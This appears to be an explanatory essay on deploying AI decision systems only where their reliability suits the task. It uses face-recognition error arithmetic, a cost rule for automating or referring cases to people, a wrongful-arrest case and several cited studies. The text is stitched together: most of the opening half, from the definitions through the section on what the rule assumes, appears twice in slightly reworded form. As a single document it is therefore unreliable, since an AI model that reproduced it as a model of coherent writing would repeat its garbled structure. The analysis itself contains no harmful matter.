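# Deploying AI decision-making systems only in tasks that match their reliability

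## What a reliability profile is and how to compare it with a decision

An AI decision-making system uses information about a case to decide, or help decide, what happens next, such as whether a border gate opens, an insurer pays a claim, or a clinic calls a patient back. A system can be reliable in one task and unfit for another that looks very similar. Organisations should therefore let an AI system decide alone only where its errors would be tolerable. To apply this principle, they need to describe both the system's errors and the decision, and they need a way to compare the two.

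An autonomous decision is one that takes effect without a person reviewing it first. A gate that opens when a traveller's face matches the passport makes autonomous decisions, while a program that drafts letters for a clerk to check and sign does not. A decision that can be appealed is still autonomous if the appeal comes after it takes effect.

A reliability profile describes how often a system errs, on which inputs, in which direction, how severely, and whether it can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. The decision context covers whom the decision affects, the consequences of each kind of error, whether anyone can undo the decision, and how common the condition is that the system is meant to detect.

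A single accuracy figure leaves out most of a system's reliability profile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Two agents can have the same success rate even if one always fails on the same recognisable tasks and the other fails at random. The success rate also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as one failure each. The paper proposes twelve metrics to replace the single figure and argues that the standard for reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person approves its work, but unacceptable when it acts without approval.

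### Five terms

- A false positive flags something that is absent, and a false negative misses something that is present. A spam filter produces a false positive when it bins a job offer and a false negative when it delivers a phishing message.
- The base rate is the share of cases in which the condition sought is present. If 2 in 100 insurance claims are fraudulent, a program that clears every claim is 98% accurate and catches no fraud.
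- Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 answers that carry a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct.
- Referral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. A bank's cheque reader refers a cheque when it sends an illegible amount to a clerk.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use. A sign reader that works on clean signs may take a bird-stained stop sign for a speed limit, a failure that the opinion column *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* mentions. The column's remedy is to test a machine under the conditions in which it will operate.

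### One face recogniser, two tasks

Face-recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score for any two lists. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports that the photographs show the same person. The system's owner chooses the threshold to carry out a policy, according to Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms. A higher threshold yields fewer false matches (two people taken for one) and more false non-matches (one person taken for two). A reliability profile therefore describes a system at a particular setting.

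Suppose the owner picks a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million. At an airport gate the software compares one traveller with one passport photograph. Someone carrying a stranger's passport would get through about once in a million attempts. (That figure is for people paired without regard to looks. A thief who picks a passport because the photograph looks right has better odds, and so does a twin.)

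The same software, at the same threshold, can also be used for a search, in which police compare a photograph of an unknown person with every picture in a database of N people. Each comparison could produce a false match. If the person is not in the database, the search avoids a false match only when all N comparisons do, so Grother gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate for one comparison. This chance is roughly N × FMR when N × FMR is small. The expected number of false matches is N × FMR, however large N × FMR is.

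| Photographs compared | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (passport gate) | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

With 10 million photographs, the search returns about ten false matches, and only about 1 search in 22,000 would return none. The algorithm and threshold are the same as at the gate, but each decision now involves more comparisons.

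The 500-person row comes from Grother's example of a casino that checks every visitor against a list of 500 known cheats. At one false alarm per 2,000 searches, 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alarms a day. The likelihood that an alarm is correct then depends on the base rate, which is the share of visitors who are on the list. If one listed cheat comes that day and the software catches them, five of the six alarms are still false, and if none comes, all five are false.

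Operators can limit false matches by raising the threshold as the database grows. Under the simple formula, holding false alarms to 1 in 1,000 searches against 10 million photographs requires a false match rate of one in 10 billion. Good algorithms can work at strict settings. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that one from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, with false alarms at that level of 1 in 1,000. Grother adds that some algorithms depart from the formula and keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the database grows. The ten false matches therefore result from using a gate's setting for a search, and do not prove that large searches cannot work. A buyer who knows only the one-in-a-million figure cannot tell whether a system will produce that many false matches in a large search.

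The other half of the profile, the false non-matches, depends heavily on the photographs. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, by Neurotechnology, a software company that competes in NIST's tests, summarises NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. When algorithms compared visa photographs with pictures taken by border officers, at a false match rate of one in a million, the best algorithm failed to match 0.14% of genuine pairs and the median one 0.78%. Pictures from unattended kiosks were much harder to match because travellers' heads tilt downwards, the frame cuts off part of some faces, and other people stand in the background. With kiosk pictures, the best algorithm failed on 3.34% of genuine pairs and the median on 13.17%, even at a looser setting that allows ten times as many false matches. A median algorithm would therefore turn away 78 of every 10,000 honest travellers with an officer's camera and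 1,317 with a kiosk. If a person at a desk can wave them through, 78 is a minor nuisance, but 1,317 would create a second queue.

False match rates also differ between groups of people. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother's figures for men aged 20 to 35 range from about 1 in 24,000 for pairs from Eastern Europe to about 1 in 1,600 for pairs from parts of Asia. He uses an invented example to show how such differences affect database searches. A database holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The example assumes that people match falsely only within their own group. A thousand searches from each group then produce 200 false alarms in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. The average false alarm rate is about 10%, although the rate is 20% for the smaller group and 0.8% for the larger.

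A false match in a police search can put someone in jail for months. In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the case based on her lawsuit. An investigator in West Fargo ran the photograph on a suspect's fake ID through face-recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media picture as a possible lead. The complaint alleges that a detective in neighbouring Fargo then sought an arrest warrant without a thorough investigation. Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve, after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts and the case collapsed. Unrelated probation matters accounted for part of her detention. She is suing for $10 million.

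According to the television network A&E (2026), the software was Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures. At a rate of one false match in a million, a search would produce a thousand false matches for every billion pictures. The threshold Clearview used in this search is not public and may have been far stricter. The American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on face recognition.

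In the Lipps case, an investigator, a detective and whoever granted the warrant were all involved between the match and the arrest, so formally no machine made the decision. But review corrects errors only if the reviewer can catch them, and a search of billions of pictures tends to return the stranger who most resembles the suspect, which is the hardest comparison to judge. People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces anyway. Grother rates software far above them at it, especially when they lack training, sleep or time, and he pairs human review with "applied case info" as the safeguard against false positives. Lipps was cleared by bank records, and a second look at the photographs might not have cleared her.

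### When to decide automatically and when to refer

A simple rule compares the expected cost of the two options. Let p be the system's error rate on cases of the kind in question, L the loss from an error, r the cost of referring a case to a person, and h the human error rate on those cases. Deciding automatically costs p × L per case on average. Referral costs r for certain, plus h × L for the errors that the person makes. Deciding automatically is better when

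p × L < r + h × L,

or, after dividing by L, when p < h + r/L.

If an error costs $5,000, a referral costs $20, and people get 0.5% of cases wrong, then r/L, the referral cost divided by the error cost, is 0.4%. The system's error rate must therefore be below 0.5% + 0.4% = 0.9%. If an error costs $500 instead and nothing else changes, r/L rises to 4% and the limit becomes 4.5%.

A system that errs in 2% of cases falls between those limits. If each error costs $5,000, automatic decisions lose an average of $100 per case, while referral costs $45 ($20 for the reviewer's time and $25 for the reviewer's mistakes). If each error costs $500, automatic decisions lose $10 per case and referral costs $22.50. The system should therefore refer its cases in the first setting and decide them in the second, even though its reliability profile is the same in both.

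As L grows, r/L shrinks towards zero and the limit falls towards h, so the system must be about as accurate as the person it replaces when errors are very costly. A mediocre system can be worth using when errors cost little, because checking it costs more than its mistakes. The rule does not assume that reviewers are accurate. If they are careless, h is high and the limit rises with it.

Most decisions have two kinds of error with different price tags, so p × L needs splitting. Write b for the base rate, m for the share of present conditions that the system misses, and f for the share of absent ones that it flags. The expected loss per case is then

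b × m × (loss from a miss) + (1 − b) × f × (loss from a false alarm).

Go back to the insurance claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Suppose a program misses 20% of the frauds, at $1,000 each, and wrongly rejects 1% of honest claims, at $5,000 each once the claimant's hardship counts. Misses cost $4 per claim on average and false alarms $49. The program looks much worse at catching fraud than at sparing the honest, yet nearly all the harm comes from the 1%, because honest claimants outnumber the others by 49 to 1. (Medical screening has its own measures for this effect, called predictive values.)

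The choice can also differ from case to case. Suppose the 2% error rate is an average over 80% of cases that are easy, where the system errs 0.2% of the time, and 20% that are hard, where it errs 9.2% of the time. With $5,000 at stake, deciding the easy cases and referring the hard ones costs $17 per case overall, against $45 for referring everything and $100 for referring nothing. Most of the practical gain from a reliability profile comes from splitting cases this way, which depends on the system's confidence scores sorting them correctly.

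Calibration alone does not make confidence scores useful for choosing which cases to refer. A system that attaches 98% confidence to every answer and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. The scores must also separate likely errors from likely successes, a property that Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination and measure separately. Scores sometimes fail to do this in the cases where it matters most. In face searches that NIST (2019) ran, the right person ranked first for at least 5% of images but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human reviewer had to decide. The 2019 figure is out of date as a measure of accuracy, but weak scores like these are a standard reason for referral.

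The $17 in the example is probably too low, because it assumes that people err on hard cases at the same 0.5% rate as on the others. If reviewers get 3% of the hard cases wrong, each hard referral costs $170 and the total comes to $42 per case, against $70 for referring everything and $100 for referring nothing. The calculation should therefore use the h for the cases that reach the reviewer.

### What the rule assumes

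The rule treats p as known, but in practice p is an estimate from a test, and it holds only for cases like those in the test. For example, if a gate was tested with an officer's camera, its error rate at a kiosk is unknown until someone measures it there.

The decision rule also treats losses as bounded and comparable. A misdirected parcel and the time of the clerk who could have caught it are easy to convert into dollars, but six months in jail is not. The person jailed also bears that loss, while the police department saves an hour of checking. If the department entered only its own costs into the formula, the result would justify very little checking. Averages are also misleading when some errors are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues define the risk from an agent as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, the same product as p × L, but they leave it out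 of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would look fine if the two were combined. They instead treat any worsening on safety as breaching a hard limit. I think the decision rule needs a hard limit too, one that excludes automatic decisions whose worst error nobody could accept or repair before the arithmetic is applied to the rest.

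## What a reliability profile is and how to compare it with a decision

An AI decision-making system uses information about a case to decide, or help decide, what happens next, such as whether a border gate opens, an insurer pays a claim, or a clinic calls a patient back. Such a system can be reliable at one task and unfit for another that looks much the same. Organisations should therefore let an AI system decide alone only where its errors are tolerable for that decision. To apply this principle, they need to describe the system's errors, describe the decision, and have a way to compare the two.

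An autonomous decision takes effect without a person reviewing it first. For example, a gate that opens when a traveller's face matches the passport makes autonomous decisions, while a program that drafts letters for a clerk to check and sign does not. A decision that can be appealed afterwards is still autonomous, because it has already taken effect.

A reliability profile describes how often a system errs, on which inputs, in which direction, how severely, and whether it can flag its likely errors. The decision context covers whom the decision affects, how much harm each kind of error does, whether anyone can undo the decision, and how often the condition the system looks for occurs.

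A single accuracy figure leaves out most of a reliability profile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Two agents can have the same success rate even if one always fails on the same recognisable tasks and the other fails at random. The success rate also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as one failure each. The paper proposes twelve metrics to replace the single figure and argues that agents with more autonomy should meet a higher standard. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant when a person approves its work, but unacceptable when it acts without that approval.

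### Five terms

- A false positive flags something that is absent, and a false negative misses something that is present. A spam filter produces a false positive when it bins a job offer and a false negative when it delivers a phishing message.
- The base rate is the share of cases in which the condition sought is present. If 2 in 100 insurance claims are fraudulent, a program that clears every claim is 98% accurate and catches no fraud.
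- Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 answers that carry a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct.
- Referral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. A bank's cheque reader refers a cheque when it sends an illegible amount to a clerk.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which makers built or tested a system and those it meets in use. A sign reader that works on clean signs may take a bird-stained stop sign for a speed limit, a failure that the opinion column *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* mentions. The column's remedy is to test a machine under the conditions in which it will operate.

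### One face recogniser, two tasks

Face-recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score for any two lists. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports that the photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms, Grother (2026) explains that the system's owner chooses the threshold to carry out a policy. A high threshold yields fewer false matches (two people taken for one) and more false non-matches (one person taken for two). So a reliability profile always describes a system at a particular setting.

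Suppose the owner picks a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million. At an airport gate the software compares one traveller with one passport photograph. Someone carrying a stranger's passport would get through about once in a million attempts. (That figure is for people paired without regard to looks. A thief who picks a passport because the photograph looks right has better odds, and so does a twin.)

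Police can also use the same software, at the same threshold, to search for an unknown person by comparing a photograph with every picture in a database of N people. Each comparison could produce a false match. If the person is not in the database, the search avoids a false match only when all N comparisons do, so Grother gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate for one comparison. This chance is roughly N × FMR when N × FMR is small. The expected number of false matches is N × FMR at any size.

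| Photographs compared | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (passport gate) | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A search of 10 million photographs yields about ten false matches, and only about 1 in 22,000 such searches would return none. The search uses the same algorithm and threshold as the gate but makes more comparisons for each decision.

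The 500-person row comes from Grother's example of a casino that checks every visitor against a list of 500 known cheats. At a rate of one false alarm per 2,000 searches, 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate of listed cheats among visitors. If one listed cheat visits that day and the software catches them, five of the six alarms are for innocent people, and if none visits, all five alarms are false.

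Operators can compensate by raising the threshold as the database grows. Under the simple formula, holding false alarms to 1 search in 1,000 against 10 million photographs requires a false match rate of one in 10 billion. Good algorithms can work at strict settings. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that one from NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, with false alarms held to 1 search in 1,000. Grother adds that some algorithms depart from the formula and keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the database grows. The ten false matches therefore result from using a gate's setting for a search, and they don't prove that large searches cannot work. A buyer who knows only the one-in-a-million figure cannot tell whether a large search would produce that many false matches.

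The other half of the profile, the false non-matches, depends heavily on the photographs. Neurotechnology, a software company that competes in NIST's tests, summarised the results as of 19 October 2026 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. When algorithms compared visa photographs with pictures taken by border officers, at a false match rate of one in a million, the best algorithm failed to match 0.14% of genuine pairs and the median one 0.78%. Pictures from unattended kiosks were much harder to match because travellers' heads tilt downwards, the frame cuts off part of some faces, and other people stand in the background. The best algorithm failed on 3.34% of these genuine pairs and the median on 13.17%, even at a looser setting that allows ten times as many false matches. If gates performed as in these tests, a median algorithm would turn away 78 of every 10,000 honest travellers with an officer's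 camera and 1,317 with a kiosk. A person at a desk could let the 78 through, but 1,317 would form a second queue.

False match rates also differ between demographic groups. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother's figures for men aged 20 to 35 range from about 1 in 24,000 for pairs from Eastern Europe to about 1 in 1,600 for pairs from parts of Asia. A hypothetical example in the same slides shows how such differences affect database searches. The database holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 people from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The example assumes that false matches occur only within a group. A thousand searches from each group then produce 200 false alarms in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. These are rates of 20% and 0.8%, so the average of about 10% does not describe either group.

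A false match in a police face-recognition search can put someone in jail for months. In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the case, drawing on her $10 million lawsuit. An investigator in West Fargo ran the photograph on a suspect's fake ID through face-recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media picture as a possible lead. The complaint alleges that a detective in neighbouring Fargo then sought an arrest warrant without a thorough investigation. Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve, after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts and the case collapsed. Part of her detention was due to unrelated probation matters.

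According to the television network A&E (2026), the software was Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures. At a rate of one false match per million pictures, searching each billion would produce a thousand false matches, though this search may have used a far stricter threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on face recognition.

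In the Lipps case, people formally made the decisions. An investigator, a detective and whoever granted the warrant were all involved between the match and the arrest. But review corrects errors only if the reviewer can catch them, and a search of billions of pictures tends to produce the hardest possible comparison, the stranger who most resembles the suspect. People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces anyway. Grother rates software far above them at this task, especially when they lack training, rest or time, and proposes human review together with other information about the case as the safeguard against false positives. In the Lipps case, that other information was bank records, which cleared Lipps when a second look at the photographs might not have.

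### When to decide automatically and when to refer

A simple rule compares the expected cost of the two options. Let p be the system's error rate on cases of the kind in question, L the loss from an error, r the cost of referring a case to a person, and h the human error rate on those cases. Deciding automatically costs p × L per case on average. Referral costs r for certain, plus h × L for the errors that the person makes. Deciding automatically is better when

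p × L < r + h × L,

or, after dividing by L, when p < h + r/L.

If an error costs $5,000, a referral costs $20, and people get 0.5% of cases wrong, then r/L is 0.4%, and the system's error rate must be below 0.5% + 0.4% = 0.9%. If an error instead costs $500 and nothing else changes, r/L rises to 4% and the limit becomes 4.5%.

A system that errs in 2% of cases falls between those limits. With $5,000 at stake, automatic decisions cost an average of $100 per case, while referral costs $45 ($20 for the reviewer's time and $25 for the reviewer's mistakes). With $500 at stake, automatic decisions cost $10 and referral costs $22.50. The system should therefore refer cases when $5,000 is at stake and decide them automatically when $500 is at stake, even though its reliability profile is the same.

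As L grows, r/L shrinks towards zero and the limit falls towards h, so where each error causes a very large loss, the system must be about as accurate as the person it replaces. Where the loss is small, a mediocre system can be worth using, because checking it costs more than its mistakes. The rule does not favour human reviewers. If they are careless, h is high and the limit rises with it.

Most decisions have two kinds of error with different price tags, so p × L needs splitting. Write b for the base rate, m for the share of present conditions that the system misses, and f for the share of absent ones that it flags. The expected loss per case is then

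b × m × (loss from a miss) + (1 − b) × f × (loss from a false alarm).

Go back to the insurance claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Suppose a program misses 20% of the frauds, at $1,000 each, and wrongly rejects 1% of honest claims, at $5,000 each once the claimant's hardship counts. Misses cost $4 per claim on average and false alarms $49. A 20% miss rate looks like the program's main weakness, yet nearly all the harm comes from the 1%, because honest claimants outnumber the others by 49 to 1. (Medical screening has its own measures for this effect, called predictive values.)

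The system can also decide some cases and refer others. Suppose the 2% error rate is an average over 80% of cases that are easy, where the system errs 0.2% of the time, and 20% that are hard, where it errs 9.2% of the time. With $5,000 at stake, deciding the easy cases and referring the hard ones costs an average of $17 per case, compared with $45 for referring everything and $100 for referring nothing. The saving depends on the system's confidence scores correctly separating easy cases from hard ones.

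Calibration alone does not make confidence scores useful for choosing which cases to refer to a person. A system that attaches 98% confidence to every answer and is right 98% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no help in picking out the errors. The scores must also separate likely errors from likely successes, a property that Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination and measure separately. In face search tests by NIST (2019), for at least 5% of images, the right person came top of the list but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide. Algorithms have improved a great deal since, but weak scores remain a standard reason for referral.

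The relevant h is the reviewers' error rate on the cases they receive. The $17 total is based on an h of 0.5% even for hard cases, which is optimistic. If reviewers get 3% of the hard cases wrong, each hard referral costs $170 and the total rises to $42 per case. That is still less than full referral, which now costs $70, and full automation, which costs $100, but the saving over full automation falls from $83 to $58.

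### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes p is known, but in practice people estimate it from a test, and the estimate holds only for cases like those tested. If a gate was tested with an officer's camera, its error rate at a kiosk is unknown until someone measures it there.

The formula also treats losses as bounded and comparable. It is easy to agree on a dollar value for a misdirected parcel and for the time of the clerk who could have caught it, but not for months in jail. The police department also saves the hour of checking, while someone else spends those months in jail. A department that entered only its own costs into the formula would conclude that it should do very little checking.

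An average is misleading when some errors are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, the same product as p × L, but they leave it out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% could still score well if risk were averaged in, so they treat safety as a separate, hard constraint. The decision rule needs a similar constraint. An organisation should first rule out automatic decisions whose worst error nobody could accept or repair, and then apply the arithmetic to the rest.

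The formula also counts each case separately, so it ignores whether errors occur together. Software repeats a mistake wherever the same kind of input appears, whereas a clerk who misreads a claim gets only that claim wrong. A system that handles 10,000 cases a day with an error rate of 0.5% might make 50 errors every day, which a complaints desk can find and correct. It might instead make no errors for 199 days and then, after a change in the incoming data, get all 10,000 cases wrong on the 200th. Both patterns have the same p, but no complaints desk could handle 10,000 errors in one day.

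### What a clean test can establish

Vendors sometimes report that a system made no errors in testing. How much that is worth depends on the number of cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass without error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

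If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the error rate p, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but a rate above it would produce no errors in n cases less than 5% of the time.

With $5,000 at stake, the system's error rate had to stay below 0.9%. A run of 300 cases without an error bounds the rate only at 1%, so about 333 are needed. With $500 at stake and a limit of 4.5%, 67 error-free cases are enough. Showing a false match rate of one in a million takes 3 million comparisons without a false match, which is feasible for software that compares stored photographs. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight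 hours. Showing that by trial alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so aviation engineers model the ways a system can fail instead of relying on a clean record.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred photographs of ten people are closer to ten cases than to 300. Subgroups also need their own count. If 30 of the 300 cases come from one group of people, the bound for that group is 10%, even if the system made no errors in all 300. A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a vendor who leaves the only error out of the record lowers the reported bound by more than a third.

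### Questions for assessing a match

- Does the decision take effect before anyone reviews it? If someone does review it, do they have information that the system lacked?
- How often does the system err on cases like these, with false positives and false negatives counted separately, and for each group of people or type of input?
- How common is the condition sought, and how many comparisons go into one decision?
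- What does each kind of error cost, who bears the cost, and can anyone reverse it?
- Do the confidence scores separate likely errors from the rest well enough to choose which cases to refer?
- What does a referral cost, and how often do reviewers err on the cases they receive?
- How many independent cases stand behind the claimed error rate, and did they come from the place where the system will work?
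- Could one fault cause many errors at once, and how soon would anyone notice?

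## The argument for limiting autonomous decisions to suitable tasks

Checking whether a system's errors are acceptable for a decision costs money and delays the launch. Under the argument for limiting autonomous decisions, the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, must do this work before launch. The argument has four premises.

1. A system's errors vary from task to task, so good results in one task are weak evidence about another.
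2. Deployers often infer that a system is fit from its general competence or from a vendor's average figure.
3. When a system decides alone, nobody is there to catch an error before it takes effect.
4. The cost of an error often falls on people who did not choose the system.

The conclusion is that the deployer should show that the system is fit for the particular task before letting it decide alone. This also depends on an unstated moral premise, that whoever exposes other people to a risk owes them evidence that the risk is acceptable. Someone who rejects the moral premise could accept all four stated premises and still prefer to launch first and correct mistakes later.

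### Failures that a general test would miss

A face recogniser may suit a passport gate but not a police search, because its errors vary by task. The column *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* traces this difficulty to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied hand-written rules to jobs such as medical diagnosis. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that even when human experts can state their rules, they cannot state how they know which rules are relevant to a particular case. The column finds a similar weakness in neural networks, which may not detect that they are being used outside the conditions they were trained for. This matters a great deal for autonomous decisions, because a system that does not detect the problem will not refer the case to a person. The column also predicted that neural networks were unlikely to perform at the level of human experts,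 which has proved wrong in many fields. But a system that performs at that level in one setting still has to be checked before it is used in another.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied how deployed systems fail. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or as data-driven did harm because it did not work, and sorted the failures into four groups.

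| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | The data have no plausible link to the target, or the necessary data do not exist | Software that claims to infer criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation or missing safety features | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose builders had to discard two-thirds of their records |
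| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks or unplanned uses | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication failures | False claims, or sale for a purpose the product cannot serve | Amazon promoted face recognition with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said police should use 95% or 99% |

Using a model with good benchmark scores would have prevented few of these failures. Better models may reduce some types of failure, but no improvement will let a model identify criminals from their faces. The 283 cases can't show how common failure is, because the researchers chose only cases where something had failed. But they do show that many kinds of failure have little to do with a model's measured skill.

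Raji and colleagues also argue that critics of AI share the vendors' assumption that the products work. Audits of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects protected groups at no less than 80% of the usual rate, and rarely test whether it predicts job performance.

### How people misjudge where a model will succeed

Nobody can try a language model on every question it might face, so people try a few and extrapolate. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this and includes an example of how a better model can give worse results. Model A answers all arithmetic questions correctly but no others. Model B also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly, but it fails at single-variable calculus. Users of A soon learn to give it only arithmetic, so it gets everything right. Users of B see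 it solve multivariable calculus and trust it with all mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of the three kinds of question, B gets a third of them wrong.

In the experiment, online participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks, used them to train a program to predict people's beliefs, and compared those beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models.

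The scoring took account of stakes through a weight, α, which is how many times as bad it is to trust a wrong answer as to pass up a right one. If b is the probability a person gives to the model being right, each question scores b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, and the total is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The person should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

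At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, scoring 0.569. At 99% it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored 0.392. That gap is too small to rank the models with much confidence. The low scores are more worrying, because at the 99% threshold (α = 99) a score is close to the average probability of error that people assigned to questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 therefore means that people gave the model, on average, a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and the figure is much the same for all eight models.

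The models are years old, and a program estimated the beliefs used in the final comparison. The participants also saw only one answer before revising each estimate. A purchasing team with months of trial data should do better than they did, but a manager who has only watched a sales demonstration is in much the same position.

### Who pays for the errors

In 2014 the BBC uncovered organised cheating in Britain, where stand-ins were sitting English exams for international students. According to Raji and colleagues, the testing company, ETS, then used voice-recognition software to search its recordings for stand-ins. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to validate the results and had not yet sought expert opinion on them.

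Experts later estimated the software's error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 results marked invalid, between 340 and 10,200 were wrong. About 12,500 people appealed against immigration decisions and 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the allegation. Testing the software on recordings of candidates known to be genuine could have narrowed the range of error estimates before anyone lost a visa. The Home Office had little reason to pay for such a test, because the students suffered the consequences of its mistakes.

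Raji and colleagues conclude that assessing and honestly reporting what a product can do should be a minimum requirement for mass deployment. Similarly, under American sales law, a seller who knows the buyer's particular purpose, and knows that the buyer relies on the seller's judgement, implicitly warrants that the goods are fit for that purpose. But compensation for a breach is limited roughly to the value of the sale. That would be little help to someone who had lost a visa, which is a reason to ask in advance for evidence of what a product can do.

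### Predictions that should not decide even when they are accurate

Showing that a system predicts well may not be enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. This class includes a system that admits the college applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not a fixed test-score rule or software that imitates past admissions officers.

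The researchers examined eight prominent uses, including pre-trial detention, child-maltreatment investigations, hiring and lending. They looked for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of all seven in each use. Distribution shift, the limited predictability of people's lives, and gaming by applicants mainly threaten accuracy. The other four flaws remain even if the system predicts its target well.

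- A correct prediction may not indicate what to do. A school may rightly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring is wasted if the student is leaving because of a planned move to another city.
- The system may predict the wrong thing. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record arrests, which also depend on where police patrol.
- Groups with different base rates receive different kinds of error, for reasons of arithmetic.
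- People can contest a decision only if they get an explanation and a review, and providing both uses up much of the saving that justified the software.

Software that predicts reoffending can be equally reliable when it flags people in two groups, yet wrongly flag people in one group more often. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 60% of those flagged will reoffend, and the software flags 60% of those who will reoffend. In a group where 500 will reoffend, it flags 300 of them and 200 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 40%. In a group where 200 will reoffend, it flags 120 of them and 80 of the other 800, a rate of 10%. A defendant who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. This difference would disappear only if the software predicted perfectly or both groups reoffended at the same rate.

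Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, unless the developer justifies how a particular one avoids the flaws. They accept that a travel agency may predict who wants a holiday and advertise accordingly, because little is at stake. They ask for more justification where the state decides, where people have no alternative, or where the decision imposes a burden such as detention. They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. In the milder abstract of the 2024 journal version, they no longer call the practice presumptively illegitimate and instead say that it fails "on its own terms".

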